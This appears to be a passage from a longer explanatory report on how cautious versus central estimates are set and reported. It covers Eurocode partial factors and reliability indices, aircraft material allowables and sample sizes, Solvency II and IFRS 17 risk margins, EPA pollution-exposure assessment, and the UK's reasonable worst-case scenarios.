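The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average safety margin and zero. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ordinary buildings, CEN's EN 1990 sets a target index of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

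Few engineers want to calculate β for every beam. The code lets them compare one cautious resistance with one cautious load effect instead, and sets how cautious each must be by giving resistance a weight of 0.8 and loads a weight of 0.7:

- P(resistance below its design value) = Φ(−0.8 × 3.8) = Φ(−3.04), or about 0.12%
- P(load effect above its design value) = Φ(−0.7 × 3.8) = Φ(−2.66), or about 0.39%

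The weights are below 1 because an unusually weak column and an extreme load seldom occur together. If the engineer set both figures 3.8 standard deviations from their means, and the two spreads were equal, the index would be about 5.4 and the failure probability about 1 in 26 million. The margins would multiply as they do in the council's five-factor storm estimate, which the weights are meant to prevent.

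Fixed weights can't suit every structure. For normal distributions, weights of 0.8 and 0.7 meet the target when the standard deviation of the load effect is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the resistance. CEN permits them for ratios from 0.16 to 7.6, but at the top of that range the reliability index is only about 3.0, which means a failure probability of about 1 in 800.

The safety factor is the characteristic value divided by the design value. If strength is lognormal and V is the standard deviation of its logarithm, the factor is exp((3.04 − 1.64) × V). A mean of 38 and a 5% quantile of 30 imply that V is about 0.14, which gives a factor of only 1.2. The factor of 1.5 also has to cover other uncertainties, such as errors in the calculation, deviations in the column's dimensions and differences between concrete in a laboratory cylinder and in a building.

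So the 0.12% is the chance that the strength of the finished column, with all these uncertainties, falls below its design value. The chance that a test cylinder is weaker than 20 MPa is much smaller, about 1 in 9,000 if cylinder strengths are normally distributed and about 1 in 440,000 if they are lognormal. Both distributions have a mean of 38 MPa and a 5% quantile of 30 MPa, so ordinary test results would hardly distinguish them.

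This derivation makes the factors look more scientific than they are. CEN acknowledges that most of them come from "a long experience of building tradition". Committees chose values in line with what had worked before. CEN calls the failure probabilities "notional" and notes that actual failures depend heavily on human error, which the factors do not cover. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, reported that researchers on the committees for individual materials still did not generally calibrate their rules to a reliability target, probably because the method seemed too complex.

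The results are uneven as well. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculated the index for structural members designed with the factors that different countries had chosen. At a typical ratio of loads, it ranged from 2.9 to 6.8, which corresponds to failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. These figures shouldn't be taken quite literally, because they are sensitive to the choice of distribution, according to *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*.

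### The second-generation Eurocodes

CEN is replacing the whole family of standards but keeping the three strengths. In the workshop slides of JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), safety factors of this kind, called "partial factors", are still the "default method". The British edition of the new concrete code came out in November 2023, but according to The Concrete Centre's *2nd Generation Eurocode 2* (2023), the old one remains the UK default until it is withdrawn in 2028.

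Two of the changes that JRC lists directly affect the concrete figures. The new code lets designers set the reference age for strength later than 28 days, which suits cements that harden slowly. It also has a brittleness factor, which lowers the design strength of very strong concretes because they fail more suddenly. Ordinary C30/37 concrete keeps its design strength of 20 MPa under the default factor.

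The larger change is an annex with a method for adjusting the factors. An engineer who can show that strength or dimensions vary less than the code assumes can calculate a lower factor from the reliability target. The old code already allowed this, but the new one gives more detailed guidance. The target is less settled, and *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes an ongoing discussion about reliability levels and load factors.

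### Aircraft materials and doubt about the sample

CEN defines a characteristic strength by reference to "a hypothetical unlimited test series". Real test series are short, and a laboratory may happen to test ten unusually strong specimens. EN 1990 makes some allowance for this by setting the figure further below the mean when there are few tests. With unlimited tests on a normally distributed strength, the 5% quantile is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. With ten tests and an unknown standard deviation, the engineer subtracts 1.92 sample standard deviations from the sample mean. CEN compares its method with a classical confidence level of 75%, at which about one test series in four would give a figure above the true 5% quantile.

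Aircraft designers allow more for bad luck in the strength they may assume for a material, which they call its "allowable". There are two main kinds. An A-basis allowable is a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. A B-basis allowable lowers the 99% to 90% and keeps the same confidence. The 95% confidence means that if many laboratories repeated the whole test programme, at least 95% of them would arrive at an allowable that the stated share of the material really does exceed.

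The US rule for large airliners, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires the 99% level where the failure of a single part would destroy the component's integrity, and the 90% level where other parts would safely take over the load. Earlier versions required the A and B values from military handbooks, but the current one sets the probability and confidence without prescribing a statistical method. The eCFR rule for small aeroplanes is looser and requires a probability that suits how critical the part is.

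An engineer can use the strength of the weakest of n specimens as the allowable, without assuming any shape for the strength distribution. The required n can be derived in four steps.

1. The method goes wrong only if the weakest specimen is stronger than the true 1% quantile, which means that every specimen is.
2. One specimen has a 99% chance of being above that quantile, so n independent specimens have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all being above it.
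3. For 95% confidence this chance must be at most 5%, so 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 specimens.

For a B-basis value the condition is 0.90ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives 28.4, so 29 specimens are enough.

| Share of material that must be stronger | Specimens at 75% confidence | Specimens at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 29 |
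| 95% | 28 | 59 |
| 99% | 138 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,386 | 2,995 |

Most projects could not afford to test nearly 3,000 specimens, which is a good reason to estimate very rare strengths with a safety factor. The table applies to any pass-or-fail trial, including tests of AI systems. Inspectors use the same arithmetic to prove that they can find a crack of a given size. According to the damage-tolerance handbook at AFGROW, the sample size depends only on the target probability and the confidence.

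The weakest of 299 specimens is usually well below the 1% quantile. Half the time, less than 0.23% of the material is weaker than that specimen. An unusually weak specimen can lower the figure further. The engineer can use the second-weakest specimen instead, but then needs 473 specimens for an A-basis value and 46 for a B-basis value.

Assuming a normal distribution greatly reduces the number of specimens needed. Suppose tests on a metal give a mean of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The A-basis value is about 420 MPa with ten specimens, 446 MPa with 100, and 453 MPa with unlimited testing. More testing reduces the deduction from the mean, which gives manufacturers a reason to do it. But the reduction in specimens depends on the normal distribution being accurate far into the tail.

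Designers can use much less cautious values if they measure the actual part. The US airliner rule permits a higher value if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before use and confirms that the item is at least as strong as the design assumes.

### When strong material is the danger

In most calculations the danger is weak material, so the 5% quantile is the cautious choice. Where a high value is unfavourable, CEN specifies the 95% quantile instead.

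Earthquake design is the main example. Building a frame that a severe earthquake leaves undamaged is rarely economical, so engineers choose parts that will yield, usually the ends of the beams, where steel bars can stretch and absorb energy. The columns must survive because they hold the building up. A yielding beam protects its column as a fuse protects a circuit, because the force it passes on cannot exceed the force at which it yields. Engineers call this approach capacity design.

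Suppose the steel bars have a 5% quantile of 500 MPa and a 95% quantile of 600 MPa. To check that the beam can carry its everyday load, the engineer divides 500 by the factor for steel, 1.15, and uses 435 MPa. To check the column, the engineer has to assume that the beam's bars are strong, and so uses at least 600 MPa. EN 1990 also provides for a factor that multiplies this upper value. If the engineer used 435 MPa in both checks, a beam with strong bars could put 38% more force on the column than the calculation allowed for, and the column might fail first. A contractor who substitutes stronger steel in the beams can therefore make the building more dangerous.

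The same reversal occurs when concrete shrinks while its surroundings hold it in place. Concrete with a higher tensile strength builds up more force before it cracks, so the engineer needs an upper estimate of that force. For the tensile strength of C30/37 concrete, Eurocode 2 lists a 5% quantile of 2.0 MPa, a mean of 2.9 MPa and a 95% quantile of 3.8 MPa.

Even a building's own weight can be helpful or harmful. The weight of a balcony's outer end tends to tip it over, and the weight of its inner end holds it down. An engineer checking for tipping assumes a high weight for the outer end and a low weight for the inner end, although the same builders pour both from the same concrete.

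### A cautious estimate of the ground

Foundation engineers have to work with whatever soil is on the site, which varies from one site to the next, and they can test only a tiny part of it. Eurocode 7, the geotechnical code, defines the characteristic value of a soil property as "a cautious estimate of the value affecting the occurrence of the limit state". A limit state is a condition, such as collapse, in which the structure no longer does its job.

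The definition specifies no quantile and leaves the engineer to judge which value matters. A large landslide cuts through so much soil that strong and weak patches average out, and the relevant value is close to the mean strength along the slip surface. A narrow foundation might sit entirely on a weak patch, so the local strength matters more. Suppose ten tests of a clay give a mean strength of 60 kilopascals (kPa) and a standard deviation of 15 kPa. A cautious estimate of the mean, at 95% confidence, is about 51 kPa. A cautious estimate of the strength at a single point, using the EN 1990 method for ten specimens, is about 31 kPa. Two competent engineers could reach either figure from the same tests if they expected different kinds of failure.

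When geotechnical engineers use statistics, Eurocode 7 sets a 5% limit on the calculated probability that a worse value governs. Otherwise they rely on local experience and knowledge of the geology. According to JRC, the field grew out of experience and judgement and used one overall safety factor before its codes adopted partial factors.

Judgement is reasonable where there are few data, because a fixed quantile from ten tests would ignore much of what a local engineer knows. But, as with stressed VaR, nobody can check the figure by counting exceedances. Readers can also miss the difference between materials, because "characteristic value" means a measured 5% quantile for concrete but may mean an expert's opinion for clay. EN 1990 similarly lets an engineer with too few data on a manufactured material use a "nominal" value, based on experience, as the characteristic value.

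### Does stacked caution waste material?

A designer of a new building takes a low estimate of material strength, divides it by a factor, and compares the result with a high estimate of the load, which has its own factor. Critics object that these stacked margins waste concrete and steel, and critics of pollution assessments also object to stacked margins. Older codes used a single safety coefficient to cover every uncertainty, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics*. Separate factors at least let critics identify which margin is too large.

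Self-weight is the best candidate for a lower factor. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete floor accurately from its dimensions. If the weight varies by 5%, and the engineer adds 5% for errors in the calculation, the target index of 3.8 requires a factor of 1.05 × (1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.05) = 1.19, whereas the usual factor is 1.35. If all the permanent load on the example column were self-weight, the lower factor would cut the concrete it needs by about 7%. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor for the self-weight of materials that vary little, but also a slightly larger one for wind and snow. The JRC's range of indices also supports selective changes, because some structures have far more margin than the target requires and others have less. An across-the-board cut would make the weakest designs less safe.

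The objection is stronger for old structures. Making a beam in a new building a little thicker is usually cheap, but strengthening or demolishing an existing bridge is expensive, and an engineer who applies the rules for new construction may condemn a bridge that has carried traffic safely for decades. Defenders reply that engineers do not have to keep assuming a low strength once the structure exists and they can measure it.

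Suppose the drawings of a fifty-year-old building specify a characteristic strength of 25 MPa, and the owner wants to add a storey that requires a design strength of 22 MPa. The design strength based on the drawings is 25 / 1.5 = 16.7 MPa, so the building fails the check. The engineer then drills ten cores out of the columns and finds a mean strength of 42 MPa and a standard deviation of 4 MPa. The characteristic strength is now 42 − 1.92 × 4 ≈ 34 MPa, the design strength is about 23 MPa, and the building passes.

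Such a result is plausible because concrete keeps gaining strength. The formula in Eurocode 2 predicts that the mean strength of concrete made with ordinary cement rises by about 27% between 28 days and 50 years. CEN does not let suppliers use this formula to excuse concrete that failed its 28-day test. CEN (2020) gives guidance on estimating the strength of concrete in old buildings from cores and from indirect methods, such as a hammer that rebounds further from harder concrete.

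Under Part 3 of Eurocode 8, the earthquake code for existing buildings, engineers start from the mean strength of the materials, which they estimate from drawings and tests. They divide it by a "confidence factor" of 1.35 if their knowledge of the building is limited, 1.2 if it is normal and 1.0 if it is full. When they calculate the force that a yielding beam can pass to a column, they multiply the mean by the factor instead. The allowance for ignorance is therefore separate from the estimate and disappears when knowledge is full, although brittle parts also have a safety factor.

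The second-generation standards cover existing structures more fully. *Contributions of the Future Eurocode 2 for Assessment of Existing Concrete Structures* (2023) describes a new part on assessment in the basic Eurocode and an annex on old concrete. In *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues discuss reduced reliability targets and the use of inspections, monitoring and trial loads to update an estimate.

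Updating the estimate is different from reducing the target. Cores and trial loads replace an assumption with evidence, which can raise or lower the estimate. If the ten cores had averaged 30 MPa with a standard deviation of 6, the design value would have dropped to about 12 MPa. Reducing the target means accepting more risk because strengthening an old structure is so expensive. That may well be the right decision, but it isn't based on the strength of the concrete. An owner who reads only "the bridge passes" cannot tell whether the estimate rose or the target fell.

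## Rules that require both figures: insurance and pollution exposure

Insurance companies in Europe have to publish both a central estimate and a cautious figure. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, requires each company to state what it expects to pay its customers, a margin on top of that, and the capital it needs to survive a very bad year. The UK kept this structure when it left the EU but has changed some of the numbers.

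### Expected payments, margin and capital

In Solvency II, "best estimate" always means the mean, whereas in ordinary company accounts it can also mean the mode. The insurer averages all possible future payments, weighted by probability and discounted for interest, without adding a margin for caution.

The caution goes into a separate risk margin. If an insurer failed, another company would have to take over its policies, and no company would do so for the expected cost alone. It would need capital in case claims turned out higher, and investors want a return on capital. The risk margin is the cost of that capital over the remaining life of the policies:

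risk margin = c × Σ SCR(t) / (1 + r(t+1))^(t+1)

SCR(t) is the solvency capital requirement after t years, and r(t+1) is the risk-free interest rate for t + 1 years. The cost-of-capital rate, c, is the yearly return above the risk-free rate that regulators assume investors want. The capital requirement is a one-year 99.5% value-at-risk, or a one-in-200-year loss.

Suppose a home insurer has £140 million of assets and expects to pay £100 million on last winter's storm claims over the next three years. Its capital requirement is £30 million now, £18 million after one year and £8 million after two, a total of £56 million. If interest rates are zero, the risk margin is £56 million times c.

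The EU rate is currently 6%. The revised rules cut it to 4.75% (Forvis Mazars, *The Solvency II revision*) and take effect on 30 January 2027 (Callaghan, McCaw and Modasia, 2026). The UK has used 4% since the end of 2023.

| £ million | EU now (6%) | EU from 30 January 2027 (4.75%) | UK (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Risk margin | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Total liabilities | 103.4 | 102.7 | 102.2 |
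| Assets minus liabilities | 36.6 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Capital requirement | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Surplus | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.8 |

The capital requirement covers only losses that come to light within a year. If the final cost of the claims is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.12, its 99.5th percentile is £135 million, £35 million above the best estimate. Part of an increase that large would probably emerge in the second or third year. The £30 million and the £35 million each have a 0.5% chance of being exceeded, but the £30 million covers one year and the £35 million covers the whole period until the claims are settled.

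The cost-of-capital rate matters much more for life insurers, whose policies run for decades. Suppose a life insurer's capital requirement stays at £30 million for 30 years and interest rates are zero. The risk margin is then £54 million with a cost-of-capital rate of 6% and £43 million with 4.75%. In the UK it is only £14 million, because for life insurance the Risk Margin Regulations of 2023 also reduce the weight of each later year by 10% a year, to a minimum of a quarter. The revised EU rules include a time-dependent parameter too, which will reduce the £43 million further. Arthur Cox's *EU Publishes Amendments to Solvency II and IRRD* (2025) highlights the smaller margin for insurers with long-term liabilities.

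Expected claims haven't changed. The amendments aim to remove "unjustified layers of prudence" and to encourage insurers to put spare capital into productive investments, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The old margin may have been too high, but wanting more investment doesn't show that it was. Because insurers report the best estimate and the margin separately, anyone who disagrees with the new rate can recalculate the margin at the old one. They couldn't do this if insurers had lowered a single cautious forecast of claims.

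### Confidence levels in company accounts

Since 2023, insurers that use international accounting standards have had to show investors a similar split. IFRS 17, the IFRS Foundation's standard for insurance contracts, requires them to estimate an unbiased expected value of future cash flows and, separately, a "risk adjustment". This adjustment is the compensation the insurer requires for uncertainty about non-financial matters, such as how many customers will claim and how much.

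Regulators set the cost-of-capital rate in Solvency II, but IFRS 17 prescribes no method for the risk adjustment, according to the slides in *IFRS 17 Risk Adjustment*. A cautious company can therefore report a larger liability than a less cautious one with identical policies. To let readers see the difference, each company must disclose the confidence level that its adjustment corresponds to. This is the probability that payments will not exceed the expected value plus the adjustment.

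For the storm claims, the 75th percentile of the final cost is £107.7 million. An insurer that wants 75% confidence adds £7.7 million to the £100 million it expects to pay. A competitor with the same claims might add £3.4 million, which corresponds to about 63%. Their liabilities differ by £4.3 million, and the confidence levels show that the whole difference is caution. (The expected value alone has a confidence level of 52%, because the distribution is slightly skewed.)

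The IFRS Foundation also requires companies to explain separately how the expected cash flows and the risk adjustment changed over the year. If the insurer at 75% moved to 63%, its liability would fall and its reported profit would rise by £4.3 million, even though its claims had not improved. Investors could find that amount in the risk adjustment table.

Separate figures also help to explain some losses. When the expected payments plus the adjustment exceed the premiums, the company must record a loss at once. Suppose it sells a group of policies for £105 million, expects to pay out £100 million and adds an adjustment of £7.7 million. It records a loss of £2.7 million on policies from which it expects to earn £5 million. A reader who saw only the loss might think the company had priced its policies below cost.

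A confidence level can mislead when losses are rare and huge. Suppose an insurer's only policy has a 1% chance of costing £1 billion. The expected cost is £10 million, and a liability of that size has a 99% confidence level even without a risk adjustment. The confidence level would still be 99% if the possible loss were £5 billion and the company had mistakenly kept the liability at £10 million. The slides say that rare, severe risks should get larger adjustments than frequent, mild ones, but the confidence level doesn't show whether they did.

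Companies can also follow the rules without telling readers much. *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts Interim Disclosures*, a review of early reports under the standard, found that companies disclosed accounting policies for all the key elements, including the risk adjustment, but that most used boilerplate language.

### Average and highly exposed people

An insurer's best estimate and margin both concern the total it will pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also reports a central and a cautious figure for pollution exposure, but the two figures describe different people. Neighbours who share a polluted well drink different amounts of water and live there for different lengths of time, so their risks would differ even if scientists knew everything about the chemical.

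In February 1992 the EPA's deputy administrator, Henry Habicht, objected in *EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht* to the habit of giving decision-makers and the public a single number for risk. He complained that many people did not understand the difference between a one-in-a-million risk for the "average" person and a one-in-a-million risk for the most exposed person. He told every EPA office to describe both the central tendency and the high end of individual risk, along with the risk to the population as a whole and to any especially exposed or sensitive groups it could identify.

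The central figure could be the mean or the median, as long as the assessor labelled it, and Habicht recommended giving both when they differed substantially. The high end meant the risk above about the 90th percentile of the population, but no higher than that of the person at greatest risk. He distinguished it from two other kinds of figure. A "bounding estimate" deliberately overshoots, so that the assessor can say the risk is no greater than some amount. A "worst case scenario" combines conditions to produce the highest conceivable risk, and may not describe anyone.

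Assessors rarely have a complete distribution of exposures, so the method depends on the data:

- With good data, they report a percentile, such as the 90th or 95th. They can also simulate the distribution, but must then say which percentile they used.
- With limited data, they set one or a few of the most influential variables at or near the maximum and leave the rest at their means. They have to avoid impossible people, such as someone with a low body weight who eats an enormous amount.
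- With almost no data, they can start from a bounding estimate and reduce it until, in their judgement, it falls among the top 10% of real exposures. Habicht warned that the result is very uncertain.

In May 1992, EPA applied this policy to Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites (EPA 1992). Superfund staff base most clean-up decisions on the "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure reasonably expected at a site. They calculate it by combining high values for some variables with average values for others. They use the central figure for context.

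Suppose a well contains 10 micrograms of a carcinogen per litre. For the reasonable maximum, the assessor assumes that a 70 kg person drinks two litres a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years. For the central figure, she assumes 1.4 litres a day for nine years. Averaged over a 70-year life, the daily dose is 0.000117 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for the reasonable maximum and 0.000025 for the central figure. If each milligram per kilogram per day adds 0.1 to the lifetime probability of cancer, the added risks are about 12 and 2.5 in a million, respectively.

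The figure of 2.5 in a million uses a central estimate only for exposure. If the 0.1 is one of the agency's plausible upper bounds, both risk figures include extra caution about the chemical itself. Habicht asked staff to discuss such scientific assumptions separately and explain what the alternatives would imply. EPA's later update, *Guidance For Risk Characterization*, made few substantial changes but gave more prominence to explaining default assumptions, the standard choices assessors make when data are missing.

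### Multiplying cautious inputs

Habicht warned that setting every variable to its maximum almost always gives a result above anything in the real population. Suppose the risk is the product of three independent lognormal factors, such as the concentration of a pollutant, its potency and the amount of water people drink. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 0.5.

1. The 95th percentile of each factor is exp(1.645 × 0.5) = 2.28 times its median.
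2. An assessor who multiplies the three 95th percentiles gets 2.28³ = 11.8 times the median risk.
3. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3 = 0.87, because variances add.
4. The true 95th percentile of the risk is exp(1.645 × 0.87) = 4.2 times the median.
5. The assessor's 11.8 is 2.85 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

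So an assessor who meant to accept a 5% chance of underestimating the risk has accepted about 0.2%.

| How the assessor sets the three factors | Result (multiple of the median) | Percentile of the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All at the median | 1.0 | 50th |
| All at the mean | 1.5 | 67th |
| One at the 95th percentile, two at the mean | 2.9 | 89th |
| Two at the 95th percentile, one at the mean | 5.9 | 98th |
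| All at the 95th percentile | 11.8 | 99.8th |

Habicht's advice to raise only one or a few variables works well here. Raising one gives the 89th percentile, and raising two gives the 98th, close to the range he called the high end.

Critics sometimes exaggerate the effect by multiplying the 5% chances together, which for five factors gives a chance of about one in three million that the estimate is too low. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), Finkel pointed out that this counts only the cases in which every factor is too low, whereas one very low factor can be enough. He calculated the 99.8th percentile for three factors but compared it with the critics' figure for five. For three factors, the critics' method gives one in 8,000 and the correct answer is about one in 460, so the method is still badly wrong, though by less than Finkel's comparison implies.

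### The dispute over prudence

Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that the EPA's political leaders usually heard only the upper bound of a cancer risk, and rarely the most likely estimate or the plausible range. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Standard procedure used the cautious value at each step, so its estimate fell at the extreme upper end of the range.

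They wanted assessors to report the range with a probability for each estimate, and officials to use the expected value. Suppose one set of assumptions gives a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, and scientists think the lower one has a 90% chance of being right:

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1.9 in 100,000

The expected value is about a fifth of the upper figure and nearly twice the most likely one, so it still reflects the possibility that the chemical is very dangerous.

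Nichols and Zeckhauser also argued that an upper bound can lead a regulator to the more dangerous choice. Suppose one pesticide has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000, so its expected risk is 1 in 20,000. A regulator who compares upper bounds bans the uncertain pesticide, and everyone who switches to the other one doubles their expected risk. Some people would prefer the ban because it rules out the scenario with the most deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

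Defenders of cautious defaults reply that the standard method doesn't account for unusually sensitive people, because it assigns one potency to everybody. Finkel cited preliminary evidence that 5% of people may be about 25 times more susceptible to carcinogens than the average person, and 1% about 100 times. On those figures, an estimate that fits the typical person would understate the average risk by a factor of more than seven, because the most sensitive people raise the average. Assessments also tended to omit indirect exposure, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. A cautious potency can make up for these omissions, although nobody has calculated it to do so.

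Finkel also showed that a cautious figure can be more stable than a central one. In an example from one of the critics, two laboratories ran the same animal test and their results differed by one tumour. The best-fitting estimates of the risk at a low dose differed by a factor of 174, while the upper confidence limits differed by 25%. Policy based on the best fit would therefore depend largely on chance.

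His best argument is that the mean can exceed the cautious figure. If three factors are each uncertain 100-fold in either direction, the mean of their product is roughly four times its 95th percentile. An official who followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice and used the mean would then choose a higher number than one who wanted 95% confidence. The objection to stacked caution is therefore strong for factors with moderate spreads, like those in the table, and weaker when uncertainty is extreme. But in those extreme cases the mean depends mostly on the far tail, where assessors have the least evidence.

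Defaults can also shorten disputes. Nichols and Zeckhauser described an argument about benzene in which two EPA analysts thought the agency's estimate was four times too high and a physician working for industry thought it was ten times too high, even though they all used the same basic model and data. An agency that had to settle such details again for each chemical might never finish a rule, whereas a published default applies unless someone shows that it is wrong.

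Defaults can discourage research, as Finkel conceded. If an agency has promised to use whichever animal test gives the highest potency, a manufacturer can only lose by paying for another test. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, usually gain from extra tests.

Research did lower many estimates. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, published in *Resources* in the late 1980s, reported that every re-evaluation proposed so far had reduced the risk estimate, generally by a factor of about ten. Finkel suspected selection bias, since industry paid for much of the work and could choose which chemicals to study. He also examined the EPA's new figure for the solvent methylene chloride. The agency had cut its estimate of the chemical's potency by a factor of 8.8, using a model with a single best estimate for each of 46 biological quantities. When two government scientists let those quantities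 vary over plausible ranges, they found a more than 5% chance that the potency estimate should have gone up. A central estimate without a range hid this possibility, much as an upper bound alone hides the likely value.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want the official who sets the limit to add the caution openly, and Habicht reserved the "degree of conservatism" for decision-makers. Solvency II shows that this can work, because legislators cut the margin by reducing the cost-of-capital rate, without asking actuaries to change their forecasts. Habicht's policy also asks for a separate figure for sensitive people, with which an official can set a limit that protects the most sensitive 5% and defend that choice in public.

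Finkel supported making assumptions explicit but saw no workable way to separate assessment from policy completely. Insurers can separate them because they have years of claims from which to estimate a mean. Cancer assessors have only experts' judgement for the step from rats to people, so an official who wants to add a margin may have no reliable central estimate to add it to. If assessors asked several experts about perchloroethylene, the experts might disagree widely about where in the range the true value lies, but the official would at least know that the standard figure came from the top of the range.

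## How the UK defines a reasonable worst case

Unlike an insurer with years of claims, a government preparing for a pandemic or a national power cut has only a handful of past events to learn from. British officials therefore describe one bad version of events for each danger, in enough detail for a hospital or a water company to plan around it, and call it the reasonable worst-case scenario (RWCS). The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines it as "the worst plausible manifestation" of a risk, once officials have discounted highly unlikely variations.

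These scenarios make up the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

### From scenario to matrix

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry released an internal guide to the classified assessment. The guide dates from when officials looked two years ahead for every risk. With the later changes that the Cabinet Office describes, the procedure has five steps.

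1. A government department proposes a risk and becomes its owner. Under the internal guide, an accident or natural hazard needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack needed credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out, and that the UK was vulnerable.
2. The department writes a "challenging yet plausible" scenario from intelligence reports, data and historical precedents. A Cabinet Office secretariat can challenge it.
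3. The department scores the harm from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine these into one impact score from 1 to 5.
4. The department estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the next five years, or two years if the risk is malicious, because malicious threats change faster. For an attack, it weighs the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability.
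5. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government question the scores, and officials plot the result on a matrix of likelihood against impact.

The likelihood score also runs from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table convert each band into a yearly chance, assuming that the chance is the same every year and that years are independent.

| Score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, five-year risks | Yearly chance, two-year risks |
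|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

The scale is logarithmic, so each step multiplies the chance by five. On an ordinary axis 25 centimetres long, running from 0 to 25%, the lowest band would be two millimetres wide and the fourth would take up 20 centimetres. A logarithmic axis fits both rare and common risks on one page. Readers used to ordinary axes can easily underrate the differences between columns, because a risk two columns further along is about 25 times as likely.

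Readers can also misjudge how likely an attack is compared with an accident. If the dots for an attack and an accident are in the same column, the two events have the same chance of happening over their respective assessment periods, but the attack is roughly two and a half times as likely in any one year.

The impact scale is logarithmic too. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which uses a similar method, classes up to 40 deaths as minor, up to 200 as limited, up to 1,000 as moderate and up to 5,000 as significant. Anything above 5,000 is catastrophic, so 6,000 and 600,000 deaths get the same score on that measure.

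The Cabinet Office draws lines from each dot to show how confident it is in the scores. The lines give a range of positions for the same scenario on the matrix, but they don't describe a milder or worse version of the event. The 2023 register grouped the most sensitive risks into merged entries and plotted the average position of each group, so those dots may not match any scenario that a department wrote.

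### What the likelihood measures

To calculate value-at-risk, a bank first chooses a probability, such as 1%, and then uses a model to find the corresponding loss. A department writing a reasonable worst-case scenario works in the opposite order, describing the disaster first and then estimating how likely it is.

The Cabinet Office defines likelihood as the chance of the scenario "occurring at least once", but does not say how closely an event must match the scenario to count. No real flood or pandemic will match a scenario exactly. The register would give an exceedance probability if it stated the chance of an event at least as bad as the scenario.

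The council with buildings near the sea shows how much depends on the reading. Suppose its officer writes a scenario in which storms do £1 million of damage in a year. Using the same lognormal distribution as before, the chance over five years could mean any of these:

- at least one year with damage of £1 million or more, which has a 5.2% chance and scores 4
- at least one year with damage within 10% of £1 million, which has a 2.8% chance and scores 3
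- at least one year with more damage than the median, which has a 97% chance and scores 5

The first reading is the most useful to planners, and officials may well intend it. But a department that estimates likelihood by counting past floods or epidemics of every size is closer to the third reading.

An RWCS also combines the chance that a pandemic starts with the chance that a pandemic, once started, is as bad as the scenario. A hospital manager in an ordinary year can use the product of the two. After a new virus has arrived, she needs only the second, which she can't work out from the register.

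The register gives a reasonable worst-case scenario (RWCS) for a flood or a cyber attack without tying it to a stated quantile of outcomes or giving a central estimate beside it. Readers learn how bad such an event might plausibly be, but not how bad a typical one would be.

### Who decides what is reasonable

A reasonable worst case excludes "highly unlikely" variations, but the published method doesn't give the percentage at which a variation becomes highly unlikely. The department that owns the risk first decides which variations to exclude, and the Cabinet Office and the expert reviewers can object. The 1 in 100,000 threshold in the internal guide determines whether a risk goes into the assessment at all, not how severe its scenario should be.

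The government admitted in its *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* that choosing a reasonable worst case involves judgement, that there is no "right answer", and that even experts may disagree about what is reasonable.

Probability is only part of that judgement. In 2010 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, told a House of Commons committee that the RWCS leaves out scenarios so improbable that planning for them "would lead to a disproportionate use of resources" (quoted in Birch 2021, *Science and policy in extremis*).

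On that definition, the cut-off depends on cost as well as likelihood. If a precaution is cheap, it makes sense to plan for a rarer event, and if money is short, the reasonable worst case becomes milder even though the hazard hasn't changed. The definition is sensible for deciding what to prepare for but poor for describing a risk, because readers can't tell whether a milder scenario reflects better evidence or a smaller budget.

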